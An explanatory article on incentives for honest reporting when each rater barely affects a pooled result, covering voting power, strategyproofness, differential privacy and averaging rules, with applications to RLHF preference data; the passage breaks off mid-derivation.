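# Incentives for honest rating when each rater has little influence on the result

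## What does it mean for one rater to have negligible influence?

Shops, film sites, grant panels and AI companies collect judgements from many people and use only a pooled result, such as an average score or a majority choice. In a large pool, one person's rating barely changes that result, so the person gains as little from a false rating as from an honest or careful one. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people reveal what they know or want, has studied this problem for decades, mostly in elections and public spending. The problem now also arises in training chatbots, because developers train them on the choices of many human raters.

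A rater is anyone who scores or compares items, also called a "labeler" or "annotator" in papers on AI. A rater's influence is how much their report can change the pooled result while all other reports stay fixed.

### From 1,001 choices to a chatbot's behaviour

Suppose 1,001 people read the same question and the same two chatbot answers, A and B, and each picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of such a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer.

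Developers use such choices to shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard approach to aligning AI systems. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters compare pairs of answers. The developer uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

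The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

chance that a rater prefers A = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The chance that a rater chooses one answer over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored answer has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, it has a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

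With a single pair and no other data, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the ratio of votes. If 551 raters choose A and 450 choose B, the gap is ln(551/450) = 0.2025. If one supporter of A switches to B, the gap is ln(550/451) = 0.1985.

Next comes the chatbot's own training. The developer maximises the expected score minus a penalty, which is a constant τ times a measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the chatbot has moved from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against a chatbot that exploits weaknesses in the reward model. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the best odds of A against B under this objective are exp(gap/τ). A τ of 1 reproduces the raters' split of 55 to 45. A τ of 0.1 sharpens it to 88.3% for A, and our one switched vote lowers that to 87.9%. As τ approaches zero, the chatbot gives the more popular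 answer every time, and training amounts to a majority vote. (A real reward model scores many thousands of questions with shared parameters, so one comparison can also shift scores elsewhere, by an amount that only measurement can settle.)

So RLHF contains an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns all the reports into one result, even though nobody deliberately chose one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, point out that the usual methods assume one true reward function, which every rater's choices reflect apart from random noise. When raters want different things, fitting the reward model settles their disagreement in a way that is hard to see from outside.

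### How far one report can move the result

Influence is easiest to compute for an average. Changing one report always changes the average of n reports, but by at most the width of the scale divided by n. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rater who switches from one end to the other moves the average by 6/n, which is about 0.006 points for 1,001 raters.

In a majority vote, one rater's report almost always has no effect on the outcome, but very occasionally it determines the result. A rater is decisive (or pivotal) when a different report from that rater would have changed the outcome. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, define a voter's power as the chance that an option wins if the voter supports it, minus the chance that it wins if the voter opposes it. They stress that this is a causal effect with the other votes held constant, so it excludes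 what one person's vote reveals about like-minded voters.

With 1,001 raters, one of them is decisive exactly when the other 1,000 split 500 to 500. If each of the others independently favours A with probability p, the chance of that is

C(1000, 500) × p⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

where C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to pick 500 people out of 1,000. At p = 0.5 the result is about 0.025, one chance in forty. At p = 0.55 it is about 0.00017, one in six thousand.

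Moving p from 0.5 to 0.55 cuts the influence by a factor of about 150, because it multiplies the chance of a tie by (4 × 0.55 × 0.45)⁵⁰⁰, or 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is about 0.0066. The expected number of votes for A is now 550, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 500 is more than three standard deviations away. The ratio between the influence at an even split and at an uneven one grows with the number of raters, n. At an even split, the chance of a tie is close to √(2/(πn)), so a hundred times as many raters means a tenth of the influence. Ghalme and Meir (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, note that for any uneven split the chance of a tie falls exponentially in n.

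| Other raters | Each favours A with probability 0.5 | Each favours A with probability 0.55 | Probability unknown, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.00017 | 0.0050 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | about 10⁻²⁴ | 0.00050 |

The last column is included because the other two make the odd assumption that the rater knows p exactly. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, traces some large disagreements among political scientists to this assumption. For a large electorate, the model produces a very narrow peak in the distribution of vote shares. If the peak is at 50%, the chance that one vote is decisive is about 1/√n. If it is at 50.5%, the chance in an election the size of the 2004 US presidential contest is roughly one in 10²⁶⁵⁹. Yet in 1985 a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5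 million voters. Uncertainty about where the peak lies spreads the probability out, which makes the chance of being decisive close to 1/n.

Ord also derives a floor. Take the distribution of vote shares before one's own vote, and suppose it has a single peak. One half of the range, above or below 50%, then does not contain the peak, and on that half the probabilities can only rise towards the centre. The chance of an exact tie must therefore be at least the average over that half, which gives

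chance of being decisive ≥ 2 × (chance that the underdog wins) / n

A rater who thinks the less popular answer has a 10% chance of winning among 1,000 other raters must put the chance of being decisive at 0.0002 or more. This lower bound falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, gives the example of a presidential vote in California, where about 20 million people vote and the chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million.

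Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model, which predicts 1/√n, on US and European elections. They rejected it and found that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n. Chatbot comparisons differ from elections, and some pairs, such as a right answer against a wrong one, will be far more lopsided than others. But the last column roughly describes the position of a rater who sees a new pair and has no idea how the others have chosen.

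### What a rater gets out of a report

Influence is one ingredient of a rater's payoff, which one can write as

payoff = influence × stake + payment − effort − discomfort at lying + satisfaction from self-expression

The stake is how much more the rater values one result than the other. Effort covers reading the answers, checking facts and thinking. Discomfort at lying applies only when the rater reports something they believe is false, and satisfaction from self-expression is any pleasure in having one's say. The equation adapts a voting model that dates to Anthony Downs in 1957. As Ghalme and Meir state it, a person votes if the chance of being decisive times the benefit of winning, plus the value of doing their civic duty, is at least the cost of voting. That cost includes getting and processing information.

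Only the product of a rater's influence and their stake in the result shrinks as the pool grows. Reading two answers takes as long in a pool of ten thousand as in a pool of ten, the fee per task can stay the same, and lying is no less unpleasant. Suppose a rater values A beating B at ten dollars. In a pool of 1,001 where the others are expected to split evenly, choosing A instead of B is worth 25 cents to that rater through its effect on the result. If the others lean 55 to 45, it is worth less than a fifth of a cent. Even a mild distaste for lying or for reading then outweighs the rater's interest in the result. Studying honest rating in large pools therefore mostly means asking which small motives remain, whether they favor honesty, and whether a designer can add one.

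A rater may also care about how the result affects other people. Ord observes that if a voter cares about everyone the outcome affects, the total benefit grows in proportion to the size of the community, so a 1/n chance of changing the outcome no longer makes the expected benefit small. Gelman likewise holds that voting can be rational for people who care about others when the stakes are high and the race looks close. With chatbots, the people affected are the users, who can far outnumber the raters. If the better answer is worth one cent to each of a million users, a perfectly altruistic rater has $10,000 at stake, and even an influence of 0.00017 makes honesty worth $1.70. How many raters think this way is an empirical question.

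The other qualification is that raters respond to the influence they believe they have. Ghalme and Meir discuss models in which people overestimate it. In one, each voter treats a small random sample of other voters as the whole electorate. With opinion evenly split, someone who generalises from ten people would estimate their chance of being decisive at about 0.25, ten times the true figure for our pool.

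### When does a rule reward honesty?

Economists call a rule incentive compatible when honest reporting is in each participant's interest. This property has stronger and weaker versions, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

The strongest guarantee is strategyproofness, which means that no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two answers has this property, since a rater who prefers A can only help A by choosing A. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, attach two conditions. Everyone must be bound by the outcome, and the vote must not affect any other offer that people might receive. In their school funding example, a voter who prefers a proposed budget to the current one may still vote against it, hoping that the district will come back with a smaller proposal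 that the voter likes better. A rater could be in the same position if she suspects that the company drops people who often disagree with their colleagues. Her choice would then also affect her future work, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

An average is not strategyproof. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves a 5, the others' average is 4, and the rater wants the final average as near 5 as possible. Reporting 7 brings the average closer to 5 than reporting 5 does. The rater gains by exaggerating because an average responds to the strength of a report. Wojtowicz and colleagues build a strategyproof rule by reducing each person's preferences to a vote for one side on each question, so that strength no longer matters.

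However, this rater gains very little by exaggerating. With 1,001 raters, the false 7 moves the average about 0.002 points closer to what this rater wants, and nobody on a 7-point scale can gain more than 0.006 points. A rule is approximately strategyproof when no rater can gain more than a stated small amount by misreporting, so the average is approximately strategyproof with a bound of 0.006 points. Theorems about large pools of raters extend this idea to many other rules.

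We can also picture these definitions using what Wojtowicz and colleagues call an "option set", which is all the results a person can bring about by changing their own report while the others' reports stay fixed. They show that a strategyproof rule always works like a menu, where the others' reports determine the items and the rule picks the person's favourite. In our majority vote, the menu has both answers when the other 1,000 raters tie, and only one answer otherwise. Small influence means that the menu usually has one item, or that its items are nearly identical.

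Equilibrium is a looser requirement than strategyproofness. A set of strategies, one for each rater, is an equilibrium if no rater would gain by changing theirs alone. In a weak equilibrium, some raters could change without losing anything. Suppose all 1,001 raters prefer B but choose A. This is a weak equilibrium, because a single rater who switched to B would neither gain nor lose, as A would still win by 1,000 to 1. In a strict equilibrium, any rater who changed alone would lose. If raters also received a one-cent bonus for siding with the majority, the same outcome would be a strict equilibrium, because a rater who switched would lose the bonus. Strictness makes behaviour more stable, whether or not it is honest.

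### What happens at exactly zero

If raters have exactly zero influence on the result, and we leave aside payment, effort and feelings, each rater's payoff is the same whatever they report. Every report is then a best reply to whatever the others do, so universal honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone tossing a coin or everyone picking the answer on the left. Carson and colleagues reach this conclusion for surveys that cannot affect any decision, where "any response is as good as any other". They make the point against researchers who assume that people will answer a purely hypothetical question truthfully because they have no reason to lie. They argue that economic theory cannot be used to predict such answers.

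They also prove that a small influence is very different from none. If a vote meets their two conditions and the decision maker heeds it only with some probability, honesty remains the best policy as long as that probability is above zero, since a voter can only lose by voting falsely rather than honestly. Read literally, this means the incentive for honesty jumps from none at zero influence to full at an influence of 0.00017.

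The jump disappears once the payoff includes effort again. A rater who picks at random without reading the two answers will choose the one they would have preferred half the time. Reading therefore improves the expected outcome by half the product of influence and stake. For the rater with ten dollars at stake, this is about 13 cents when the expected split is even, and less than a tenth of a cent when the others lean 55 to 45. If the time spent reading is worth a nickel to the rater, reading is worthwhile only in the even case. Carson and colleagues similarly suggest that answers might grow noisier as the chance of affecting the decision falls, because people would put less effort into them. A tiny influence can therefore be enough to make a rater prefer the truth to a lie but far too small to make them read the answers.

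### Lying, carelessness and staying away

A pool of ratings can be unreliable because raters lie, because they are careless, or because the wrong people take part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes similar problems in RLHF, where labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and the platform's contracts determine who they are. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford University textbook, treats fatigue and strategic annotation as separate reasons why a person's recorded choice may differ from their preference.

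A rater has reason to lie only if the gain exceeds the discomfort of lying. The gain can come from a result the rater prefers or from payment for the false report. Having little influence on the result reduces the first kind of gain, but a bribe or a badly designed bonus can still motivate a lie.

Raters need no motive for carelessness beyond saving effort, and having little influence encourages it. In the simplest case, careless raters answer at random, which pulls the result towards an even split. If 70% of attentive raters prefer A, and 30% of the pool answers at random, A's expected share drops to 64% and the fitted score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.58, though A still ranks first. Real carelessness may do more harm than random answering. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency between a rater's answers leaned in particular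 directions in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The flips don't show which verdicts were right, but they do show that careless answers don't always cancel out. The paper also argues that some of the inconsistency comes from people who have no settled opinion on the question and make one up on the spot, and these raters may be trying hard and answering honestly.

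When some people choose not to rate, those who do are no longer a representative sample. Ghalme and Meir show that if voting is a burden and people judge their influence correctly, then in a large enough electorate only those for whom voting is no net burden will vote. The winner is whichever option these voters favour, regardless of what the whole population wants. A fee can offset the burden of taking part, so the problem probably affects voluntary feedback, such as the thumbs-up buttons under a chatbot's answers, more than ratings from hired raters. But a fee for taking part pays the same for a random answer as for a considered one. A strategyproof rule doesn't solve this either, since it guarantees only that a rater who has formed a judgement will not gain by reporting a different one.

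## How much can a rater gain by lying in a large pool?

When a rule averages the ratings, a rater can gain by exaggerating, but only slightly in a large pool. Economists worked out the general argument for markets, where people are tempted to misstate what they want in order to move a price.

### From price-taking to strategyproofness in the large

In an exchange economy, people trade goods they own at prices that balance supply and demand. If a central office computes those prices from what people report, a seller can pretend to be reluctant to sell and push the price up a little. Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no strategyproof rule can reproduce the competitive outcome in such an economy. In 1976 John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite showed that honest reporting is close to optimal in a large economy, whatever the others report, as long as prices vary continuously with the reports. Each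 trader can then treat the price as given, which economists call price-taking. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* traces a line of work from Roberts and Postlewaite through Hammond (1979), Champsaur and Laroque (1982) and Jackson (1992), who proved versions of the result for large exchange economies.

Later authors found similar results for auctions, school places and the matching of doctors to hospitals, but they used a variety of definitions of "nearly honest". Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, proposed a single one. To state it for raters, let U(r; t, m, n) be the expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a rater whose true opinion is t and who reports r in a pool of n, when each of the other n − 1 reports is an independent draw from a distribution m. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, for every m that gives each possible report some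 chance and for every amount c > 0, there is a pool size n₀ such that

U(t; t, m, n) ≥ U(r; t, m, n) − c for all n ≥ n₀ and all t and r

Once the pool is big enough, a participant gains at most c on average by lying. This must hold for every distribution m, so a participant doesn't need to guess correctly what the others tend to report. The condition is therefore stricter than an equilibrium in which honesty is the best choice only if everyone's beliefs are right.

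### Why the definition averages over the others' reports

Suppose raters choose among three answers, the answer with the most votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. One rater likes C best but mainly cares that A beats B, which is worth ten dollars to them. If the other 1,000 raters split 400 for A, 400 for B and 200 for C, an honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, and the coin decides. A false vote for A makes A win, which is worth five dollars more on average than the coin toss. The same kind of tie can occur in a pool of a million, so the largest possible gain from lying does not shrink as the pool grows.

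But the rater doesn't know the split when voting. If the others independently choose A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, one vote rarely decides between A and B, and the false vote gains the rater about 14 cents on average. With a hundred times as many raters, the average gain is about 1.4 cents. So this rule is strategyproof in the large, although it would fail a worst-case test with any number of raters.

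In an earlier draft of the paper, Azevedo and Budish (2016) defend the averaging by arguing that people in a large market may have some sense of what others want but don't know their exact reports. A worst-case test would also reject market rules that work well in practice, because one can always construct a finely balanced case in which a single bidder shifts the price a lot. The assumption of independent draws can accommodate a leaning that raters share but nobody knows in advance. A rater can average the expected gain over the possible leanings, and that average still shrinks as the pool grows. The definition does exclude a rater who knows that the others are tied.

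### An auction that passes and one that fails

Governments sell bonds through auctions in which many bidders each buy a few units. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the price at which demand equals supply. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays what they bid. Suppose a unit is worth $100 to a bidder who expects bids above $90 to win. Under pay-as-bid, an honest bid of $100 earns nothing and a bid of $91 earns $9. The gain from understating the value is just as large with a million bidders as with ten, because it doesn't depend on moving the price. Azevedo and Budish call a rule like pay-as-bid "manipulable in the large".

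Under the uniform price, the bidder pays about $90 whether or not the bid is honest. Understating the value helps only if this bidder's own bid sets the price, which becomes less likely as the pool grows. Understating also risks missing out, as when a bidder offers $91 and the price turns out to be $95. Honesty is therefore the better choice even for a bidder with no effect on the price.

Field evidence fits this division. Azevedo and Budish cite studies that found considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions but negligible underbidding in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. They also cite work that found sophisticated parents ranking a less popular school near the top of their list to improve their chances under the "Boston mechanism" for assigning school places. They find evidence of misreporting for every rule they class as manipulable in the large. They call the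 evidence on the other rules positive but incomplete, and note that some people misreport even under strategyproof rules.

In 2013, Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, adopted a course-allocation system that is strategyproof in the large but not strategyproof. Its training materials tell students that each of them is one of 1,600 and can't influence course prices. The materials advise them to report their true preferences so that the system can buy them the best schedule at those prices. The motive for honesty is that a student who lies gets worse courses.

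### What happens when everyone shares one outcome

Raters all get the same pooled result instead of individual schedules, and telling them they can't influence that result gives them no reason to be honest.

In the *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"*, Azevedo and Budish (2018) prove their main theorem by splitting the gain from a lie into two parts. Suppose Ann reports what Bob would report. The first part is what she gains or loses by receiving what Bob's kind of report receives, with the overall mix of reports held fixed. The second is what she gains or loses by shifting that mix. If nobody ever prefers what another participant gets, the first part cannot be positive. The second part shrinks at nearly the rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of participants, under any anonymous rule, meaning one that responds only to how many people gave each report.

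With one common result, Ann and Bob receive the same thing, so the first part is exactly zero. The theorem then covers every anonymous rule for pooling ratings, even a perverse one that picks the answer with fewer votes. Under that rule, a rater who prefers A can help A only by voting for B, so lying is the best policy at every pool size. Yet the rule is strategyproof in the large, because the gain from lying goes to zero as the pool grows. The property implies that honest bidders do better than liars in a uniform-price auction, but it holds in a rating pool because honest raters and liars end up equally well off.

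The second part of the gain also lets us compute an upper limit. Suppose 1,000 other raters each choose A with probability 0.5. Our rater's report changes the number of votes for A by one, which changes the probability of any outcome that depends only on that number by at most 0.025, the probability of the most likely count. Under any anonymous rule, a rater with ten dollars at stake can therefore gain at most 25 cents, whether by lying or by telling the truth, and a majority vote reaches that limit. The limit is almost the same if each of the others chooses A with probability 0.55. A majority vote then gives each rater far less influence than the limit allows, but a rule under which A needs 55% of the votes to win would come close to it.

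The classification in Azevedo and Budish's 2016 draft covers auctions, the assignment of places, matching and trade. They don't present their property as a test for voting rules, and for voting they refer to Gabriel Carroll (2013), who compares rules by how quickly the largest expected gain from manipulation falls to zero as the number of voters grows. This comparison is better suited to ratings, since the gain vanishes under all the anonymous rules and only the speed distinguishes them. But the speed doesn't show whether the remaining incentive favours honesty or lying, and under the perverse rule it favours lying.

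### How many people can have a given influence?

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, proved that under broad conditions no rule, anonymous or not, can keep everyone influential in a large pool. They call a person δ-pivotal if that person's action can change the probability of the outcome by more than δ. They show that influence is greatest when people's signals follow the same distribution and a simple majority decides. From this they derive a limit on the number of δ-pivotal people that doesn't depend on how many people take part.

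The reasoning is easy to follow when each report is an independent fair coin toss. Suppose k people each have an influence of at least δ under some rule. Average over everyone else's reports, and what remains is a rule for those k people alone, perhaps with some randomness in it. Their average influence can't exceed what a majority vote among k people would give them, which is about √(2/(πk)). So δ ≤ √(2/(πk)), and rearranging gives

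k ≤ 2/(πδ²), or about 0.64/δ²

| Influence of at least | Largest number of people who can have it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 64 |
| 0.01 | about 6,400 |
| 0.001 | about 640,000 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the pool. A company could let a panel of 63 decide by majority, and each member would have a one-in-ten chance of being decisive. It couldn't give that much influence to each of 10,000 raters, because their average influence is at most 0.008.

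A bound like this requires some noise, meaning that nobody can predict each person's report with certainty. Suppose a rule approves an answer only if all 1,001 raters approve it. If every rater is certain to approve, each has an influence of 1, since any single refusal would block the answer. If each rater instead independently refuses 1% of the time, perhaps by misclicking, the chance that the other 1,000 all approve is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and so is each rater's influence. With less noise, more people can be influential at once. If each person gives the expected report 99% of the time, a rule with its threshold close to the expected count could give about 1,600 people an influence of 0.1, compared with 64 under fair coin tosses. Human ratings are noisy enough for the bound to apply in practice.

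### Differential privacy as a guarantee against large gains

Averaging over the others' reports leaves one gap. A rater who learns that the vote is tied can gain a great deal from a lie. Differential privacy closes it, at the price of some randomness in the result. Computer scientists devised this standard to protect people whose data enter a published statistic, by making sure that the published result would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. A randomised rule M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports x and y that differ in one person's report, and for every outcome o,

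P[M(x) = o] ≤ e^ε × P[M(y) = o]

When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so one report can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 100ε percent of its value.

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, saw that a limit on what one report can reveal is also a limit on what one liar can gain. Let u(o) be a rater's utility from outcome o, between 0 and 1. Then

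expected utility from lying = Σ P[o if lying] × u(o) ≤ e^ε × Σ P[o if honest] × u(o) = e^ε × (expected utility from honesty)

Subtracting the expected utility from honesty, which is at most 1, from both sides gives

gain from lying ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (expected utility from honesty) ≤ e^ε − 1

With ε = 0.01, a rater can gain at most 0.01005 by lying, or about 10 cents if the rater has ten dollars at stake. This bound holds whatever the rater wants and whatever the others report, even if their reports are tied or coordinated. This guarantee is approximate strategyproofness, as defined in the previous section. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes, defines it the same way, with utilities between 0 and 1.

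An ordinary majority vote is not differentially private for any ε, because at a near tie one vote can change an answer's chance of winning from 0 to 1. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism is a general solution that picks each outcome with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. Suppose a two-answer vote picks each answer with probability proportional to exp(0.005 × its votes). If one rater switches sides, the difference in votes changes by 2 and the log odds change by 0.01, so ε is 0.01. With 551 votes for A and 450 for B, the odds are exp(0.005 × 101), and A wins only 62% of the time. With ten times as many raters and the same split, A wins 99.4% of the time. A large pool can therefore allow both strong privacy and a reliable result, while in a pool of a thousand, improving one weakens the other.

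(A chatbot trained with the penalty described in the previous section also picks answers with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. It doesn't inherit this guarantee, because its scores depend on the ratio of votes. If 1,000 raters choose A and one chooses B, that one rater can remove B's chances altogether by switching.)

### The same bound makes every report nearly optimal

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, raise three objections to this use of differential privacy, including that McSherry and Talwar provide no method for choosing ε. A smaller ε weakens the incentive to lie but also makes the result less accurate. More seriously for honest rating, the bound applies in both directions. Swapping "lying" and "honest" in the derivation shows that a liar loses at most e^ε − 1. With ε = 0.01, our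 rater's payoffs from honesty, lying and coin-tossing are all within about 10 cents of one another, so every possible report is approximately optimal, including the honest one.

Their third objection is that lying can still be the better choice. They demonstrate this with a seller who sets a single price based on what buyers say they would pay. A buyer who understates that amount makes a low price slightly more likely and can still buy at whatever price comes up, so understating is better for the buyer regardless of what the others do. Each buyer gains only a little, but all of them have the same reason to understate. Because differential privacy limits only the effect of a single lie, many lies in the same direction may leave the seller with a bad price.

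I think this objection rules out reading the bound as a prediction that people will be honest. The bound is still useful because it caps the reward that a mild dislike of lying has to outweigh. A rater who would give up 11 cents to avoid lying would be honest under the private rule, but the same rater might gain several dollars by lying at a known tie in a majority vote.

### Making a lie cost something

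Nissim and colleagues have the designer pick at random between two rules. With high probability, the designer uses the exponential mechanism, which gives good results but barely rewards honesty. With a small probability, the designer instead uses a rule that gives bad results but makes liars worse off. If a liar's expected loss from the second rule exceeds the most anyone can gain by lying under the first, honesty is strictly best.

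In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes. Each candidate values their favourite programme at 3, the next at 2 and the last at 1, and will attend whichever of the two funded programmes they prefer. If the government picked the pair with the highest total value, a candidate might falsely rank their second choice last to help their first choice get picked. Under the lottery, the government usually picks a pair at random, with better pairs more likely to be picked. Occasionally it picks a pair with all pairs equally likely, and assigns each candidate to whichever of the two they ranked higher.

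A candidate who swaps their second and third choices now takes a risk. One time in three, the random pair consists of exactly those two programmes, and the candidate must attend the worse one, which costs 1 unit. The expected loss is a third of a unit, or 0.11 on a scale where the favourite programme is worth 1. No other false ranking costs less. If the usual rule has ε = 0.01, a lie gains at most 0.01005 there. Let q be the probability of the second rule. Honesty is safe if

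q × 0.11 > (1 − q) × 0.01005

which holds once q exceeds about 8.3%.

An 8% chance of a random pair makes the expected outcome much worse, but this loss shrinks as the population grows. More candidates let the exponential mechanism choose well with a smaller ε, and a smaller ε lets the designer lower q. Nissim and colleagues prove that, with ε chosen well, the total shortfall from the best possible outcome is of order √(ln n/n). Ignoring the constant, that is 0.083 for a thousand people, 0.030 for ten thousand and 0.004 for a million. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) points out that the conversion destroys the privacy of the original rule, which doesn't matter to a designer who wanted only honest reports.

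The repair depends on each person having something of their own to lose. Nissim and colleagues require that any two types of participant would respond differently to at least one outcome, as candidates with different rankings do when they choose a programme. A rater who only sees a pooled result has no such response to make.

If the second rule were a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen rater's report decides everything, the usual rule could hardly respond to the ratings at all. A liar would lose under the dictatorship only if chosen. With 1,001 raters and a 10% chance of using the dictatorship, any given rater decides with a probability of about 0.0001, so the expected loss from a lie is at most that fraction of the stake. To keep the possible gain under the usual rule below this, ε must be at most about 0.00011. Even if all 1,001 raters changed their reports, the probability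 of any outcome under the usual rule could then rise by at most a factor of e^(1001 × 0.00011), or about 1.12. A larger pool doesn't help, because the chance of being the dictator and the permitted ε both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

The retraining lottery avoids this because it can penalise every liar at once. A company could copy it for raters who also use the chatbot, for example by asking them to rank three styles of answer. On rare occasions, it would draw two styles at random and set each rater's account to whichever of the two that rater ranked higher. The expected harm to a rater from lying would then be the same however many raters there are. Hired raters who never use the chatbot would need some other personal consequence, such as a payment that depends on their ranking.

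## Which way does a small influence push a rater?

The aggregation rule, sometimes together with what a rater expects from the others, determines whether the incentive favors honesty or lying, while the number of raters mostly determines how strong the incentive is. For example, a rule that picks the answer with fewer votes rewards lying however many raters there are.

### Why honesty is safe in a vote between two answers

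Suppose 1,001 raters choose between A and B, and let P(k) be the chance that A wins when k of them choose it. If k of the other 1,000 choose A, a rater who prefers A gets it with probability P(k + 1) by choosing A and P(k) by choosing B. As long as P never falls when k rises, the honest choice is at least as good for every k, so this rater doesn't have to guess what the others will do. Economists call such a choice weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. In a majority vote, it is better only when the rater is decisive.

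The expected advantage of honesty is

stake × Σ (chance that k others choose A) × [P(k + 1) − P(k)]

No term in this sum is negative. Multiplying the sum by ten or by one millionth changes the size of the advantage but not its sign, so the best answer stays the same. The advantage disappears only when the multiplier is zero.

Carson and colleagues use this reasoning to move from a binding vote to an ordinary survey. The vote can become advisory, the decision maker can grow more likely to act as support rises instead of following a fixed threshold, and a random sample can replace the full population. None of these changes makes P fall anywhere, so none gives a rater a reason to lie. The argument assumes only that people prefer a higher chance of their favourite to a lower one, so it doesn't need expected utility theory. *Consequentiality*, a later paper on the same kind of binary choice, also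 relaxes the expected-utility assumption.

The argument requires the question to be consequential. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, define a question as consequential if respondents believe that their answers might influence a decision they care about. A question can fail this test because nobody will act on the answers or because the respondent doesn't care what happens. Carson and Groves find the first case implausible for most real surveys, since few organisations would pay for a survey they plainly meant to ignore. The second case seems more likely among hired raters, many of whom may never use the chatbot they help train.

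The scaling also has to apply to everything the answer affects. Suppose the vote makes choosing A worth 25 cents to a rater, but she suspects that the company gives more work to people who choose B, and she values the extra work at 5 cents. She chooses A. If the company then announces that it will use the vote only one time in ten, A is worth 2.5 cents to her and she chooses B. Carson and colleagues derive a similar result for public goods. When a "yes" vote also raises the chance of a second offer that everyone wants, too many people vote "yes", and the excess shrinks as the first vote becomes more likely to bind. So a small influence doesn't reverse the incentive by itself, but it lets side motives outweigh it. Experiments can test whether people's answers stay the same as their influence falls.

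### An average rewards exaggeration at every pool size

Raters have a reason to exaggerate when their scores are averaged, as in the earlier example of the false 7. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, 999 scores average 6, and the one remaining rater wants the mean as close to 7 as possible. An honest 7 gives a mean of 6.001, and a 10 gives 6.004.

With n raters, a rater would have to report 7n − 6(n − 1), or n + 6, to bring the mean to exactly 7. This is above the top of the scale when there are more than four raters.

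| Raters | Best report | Gain over an honest 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.000003 |

In a larger pool, a rater gains less by exaggerating but has no reason to exaggerate less. With one other rater, this person would inflate the score by a single point, but with a million others, the best report is the end of the scale. The rater only needs to know whether the mean is likely to fall below or above 7.

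### What happens when everyone exaggerates

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 raters want a result of 6 and the other 300 want a result of 1. Honest reports give a mean of 4.5. If one person in the larger group reports 10 instead of 6, the mean rises by 0.004, and no single rater can move it by more than 0.01.

If everyone gives the report that serves them best, given everyone else's, though, the result is 6. The 300 all report 0, and the 700 report 8.57 on average, since 0.7 × 8.57 = 6. No one can gain by changing their report, because the larger group has the result it wants and the smaller group can't go below 0. No other result is stable. If the mean were below 6, the larger group would want to raise it and could do so, since the mean would be at least 7 if they all reported 10. If it were above 6, all 1,000 raters would want to lower it, and they would stop only when it fell to 6.

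So a rule can cap each rater's gain at 0.01 points and still produce a result 1.5 points away from the result of honest rating. Nissim and colleagues made the same objection to differential privacy. But if every rater would give up 0.004 points to avoid making a false report, honest reporting is stable and the mean stays at 4.5.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, showed that voting by averages has a unique strategic outcome and described it with a formula based on a median. There is also a limit to how far the outcome can stray from the honest mean. Let x be the strategic result. Everyone whose ideal is below x reports 0, so to produce a mean of x, at least a share x/10 of the raters must have ideals of x or higher. The honest mean m is therefore at least x²/10, which gives

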